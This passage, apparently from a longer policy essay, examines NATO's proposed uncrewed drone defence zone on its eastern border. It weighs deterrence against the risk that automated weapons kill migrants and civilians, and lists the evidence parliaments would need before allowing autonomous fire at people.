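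Russia's leaders also have to believe the zone will work before it can affect their decisions. They can watch the exercises, but they can also see that NATO is short of drones. Rosenberg lists resistance to electronic jamming and the authority to use autonomy among the problems still to be solved. He reasonably considers them solvable, but until they are solved, the capabilities that depend on them add nothing to deterrence.

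Nobody can measure how much the zone would reduce the chance of war, but even a small reduction could save many lives. If an invasion would kill 50,000 people, cutting its yearly chance by a tenth of a percentage point would save 50 lives a year on average. This figure is mainly useful for comparing with the number of deaths the zone might cause in peacetime.

### Where an attacker could go instead

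A Russian government that considers a large invasion hopeless may try something smaller. Brigadier General Jamie Murray, the deputy commander of the Estonian Division, told C4ISRNET that the hardest case for NATO would be a gamble with limited forces, "nibbling a bit" of a member's territory. The zone could easily stop a small column if its weapons were switched on. But a small move gives little warning, so the weapons might still be on their peacetime settings.

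Attackers can also change their method. Russian infantry in Ukraine have responded to drones by advancing on foot in groups of two or three. Two soldiers in a wood are much easier to mistake for refugees than a line of tanks is. If the zone leads Russia to use this method, attackers will be harder to identify in the situations where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians.

Drones already cross the border. NATO (2026) reported in July that such incidents had increased, particularly in the east. Some of the drones may be Ukrainian, since Schifrin and Kopelev describe the Baltic states as lying between Ukraine's long-range drones and their targets in Russia. The counter-drone phase addresses this threat directly, but Gent points out that a drone shot down over a town may fall on the town.

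An attacker could also move to a gap in the zone. Each member decides whether and how to take part, according to UNN's *Deterring Russia* (2026). Norway is not among the eight countries in the first phase, although it borders Russia in the far north. An attack there would gain Russia much less than one that cut the land route between Poland and Lithuania, so this gap may matter little. Sabotage, missiles and attacks on undersea cables would bypass the zone. T, the deaths caused by attackers who get through, should therefore include deaths from every kind of attack on any member.

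### Who would be inside

"Uncrewed" means NATO's soldiers would stay out of the zone, but other people could still live there. NATO has not settled how deep the zone would be, and Gent says the depth depends on the terrain. In Ukraine, the equivalent area can extend 15 kilometres or more from the front line. A strip 15 kilometres deep and 3,500 kilometres long would cover 52,500 square kilometres, which is larger than Estonia. It would include farms, forests and whole towns, such as the Estonian city of Narva, which faces Russia across a river.

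Murray suggests that the kill zone could lie on the Russian side of the border, because Estonia doesn't want any Russian soldiers on its soil. That would protect the people of Narva but endanger those in Ivangorod, the town across the river, whose deaths must also be counted.

Migrants are the people most likely to walk into the zone in peacetime. Since 2021 many have tried to enter Poland, Lithuania and Latvia from Belarus, and the European Union accuses the Belarusian government of sending them. In 2022 Poland finished a steel fence 5.5 metres high along 186 kilometres of the border. Polish border guards recorded roughly 110,000 attempts to cross from 2021 to 2024, nearly 30,000 of them in 2024. Polish aid groups counted more than 80 deaths in the border area over those four years, many from cold or drowning.

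About 20 people a year died on these figures, or 7 for every 10,000 attempts. The true rate per person is higher, because many people tried more than once and searchers probably missed some bodies. A parliament voting in 2027 would also need the figures for 2025 and 2026, since yearly attempts had already varied between about 16,000 and 40,000.

Suppose that automated guns stood along this stretch in peacetime. No invading soldiers crossed it in those years, so the base rate of attackers was effectively zero. If the guns wrongly fired at 5 per cent of the people they detected, they would shoot 1,500 people a year in 30,000 attempts. If half of those people died, the guns would kill 750 people a year, compared with about 20 who die now. Even if nobody died of cold any more, attempts would have to fall by 97 per cent, to about 800, to bring deaths back to 20. An operator who caught nine in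 ten of the mistakes would cut deaths from gunfire to 75 a year, still far too many.

The guns would also divert some migrants to other routes. If 3,000 people took a sea route on which one in a hundred drowns, 30 would die, which is more than the average yearly number of deaths along the whole Polish–Belarusian border.

Guards' lives also matter. In 2024 a Polish soldier died after a man stabbed him through the fence. Keeping soldiers farther from the fence would prevent such attacks, but cameras and patrols that arrive in vehicles could allow this without a gun that fires by itself. Calling the crossings a hybrid attack would not make it lawful to shoot at migrants.

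In June 2024, Poland tried to tighten control of part of the area by banning outsiders from a strip beside the fence. The ban kept out aid workers and journalists, but migrants, who were unlikely to ask for a permit, kept coming. A similar order around an automated gun would reduce the number of witnesses and rescuers much more than the number of people at risk.

Civilians would still be in the zone during a war. Governments could evacuate many residents with days of warning, but some people refuse to leave, and others are too ill. Civilians fleeing the fighting might come from both sides of the border, and they would be walking in the same direction as the invading army.

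### Peace, crisis and war

The deaths at the Belarusian border would mostly occur in peacetime, but deterring Russia only requires that it expect the weapons to work in an invasion. In the example above, peacetime automated fire would have to cut the yearly chance of a war that kills 50,000 people by 1.5 percentage points to offset 750 deaths. Locking the weapons until an invasion begins could keep nearly all of the deterrence and prevent almost all of those deaths.

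A cautious arrangement might use these settings.

| Situation | People likely to be in the zone | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Residents, foresters, migrants, border guards | Sensors on, weapons released only against drones, no weapon able to fire at people by itself |
| Crisis | The same people, evacuees, soldiers preparing defences, perhaps stray patrols | Weapons moved into place but locked, with a person approving every shot |
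| War | Invading soldiers, allied troops, refugees, the wounded, residents who stayed | Automated fire at military vehicles where the army has checked for civilians, approval for every shot at people |

Moving weapons into place could itself make a crisis worse. Under the concept text, NATO can expand the zone "to the east ahead of crisis as authorities change", but the text does not specify which authorities or how far east. This may mean only moving from prepared positions towards the border, but a Russian commander who saw hundreds of armed drones approaching could still take them for the start of an attack.

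He would have some reason to worry. Rosenberg stresses that EFDI includes the ability to attack something Russia values, and the leaked documents contain the slogan "See first. Decide first. Strike first." Fox News' *Trump's new Ukraine approach aims to pressure Russia toward peace* (2025) reports that when Donahue said in July 2025 that NATO could quickly overcome Kaliningrad's defences from the ground, the Russian politician Slutsky called the alliance a threat to global stability. Russian officials often say such things, so his reaction is weak evidence of real fear. Governments could still lower the risk by telling Russia in advance what each stage of readiness looks like.

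In a crisis, the zone has an advantage over soldiers because NATO's leaders have less reason to retaliate for a destroyed drone than for a dead platoon, as RAND's wargame study also noted. That advantage would disappear if the machines could kill a stray Russian patrol without a human decision.

Officials have not said who would switch the zone from one setting to the next. National governments normally control their own forces in peacetime, while NATO as a whole acts only when all 32 members agree. Waiting for that agreement could give Russia the time that Rosenberg fears it would exploit. Letting a local commander decide would be faster, but the commander could start a war over a false alarm.

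This dispute is already visible in air defence. A NATO official quoted by DroneXL (2026) complained that countries ask the alliance for help whenever a drone enters their airspace, and said they should lift their own restrictions in return. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, told the US Senate in March 2026 that the alliance was rewriting its air and missile defence plan for the first time in decades. Any authority over drones that the new plan gives commanders could become the model for weapons aimed at people, so parliaments should examine it even if they have no objection to shooting down drones.

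One workable compromise would let a national commander authorize automated fire for a fixed number of hours against vehicles that have plainly crossed the border in force. Only the government could extend the period or allow automated fire at people, and any officer in the chain of command could stop the weapons. A large invasion should leave time for these decisions, because Russia would need weeks to assemble its troops. In a small incursion, soldiers nearby and operators approving each shot would have to respond first.

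### What a parliament should ask for

Members of parliament cannot judge the zone from speeches and exercise reports. The table lists the evidence they would need and its status in early December 2026. "Secret" means the material probably exists but no government has released it, and "not yet produced" means there is no public sign that it exists.

| Evidence | Status |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the zone, its layers and its target dates | Public |
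| Recorded attempts and known deaths on the border with Belarus | Public, though the deaths are probably too low |
| Results of the wargames behind the concept, including how far the attackers got | Secret |
| Each country's rules on which weapons may fire without approval, and at what | Secret |
| The number of soldiers who will stay near the border once the zone is working | Secret, apart from a few units such as the German brigade |
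| Who may change the settings, and how long an order to stop takes to reach every weapon | Secret, if NATO has decided it |
| Expected deaths with the zone, with more soldiers instead, and with approval for every shot | Not yet produced |
| A legal review of each weapon in both peacetime and war | Not yet produced for weapons still on trial |
| A year's record of everyone an unarmed system would have fired at on the real border | Not yet produced |
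| Operators' decisions and errors in a test that passes targets between countries | Not yet produced |
| Results of an attack on the system planned by an independent team | Not yet produced |

Gent told Rozouvan that NATO planned to hold the cross-border test by the end of 2026. The test is an unusually good opportunity to measure how often operators approve a shot at migrants or surrendering soldiers, because the organisers could add recorded scenes of both at little cost and publish the results.

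Secrecy is justified for some of these items. Šinkūns refused to tell reporters how Latvia would meet an invasion, and a public list of which guns can fire by themselves would help Russia. A parliamentary committee can read such documents in private. It should still insist on publishing the peacetime rule, since Russia gains little from learning that a gun will not shoot migrants, and the people who live beside the gun need to know. A closed session does not help with evidence that nobody has produced. Parliament can approve the sensors and drone defences now and withhold permission for automated fire at people until the tests have been done.
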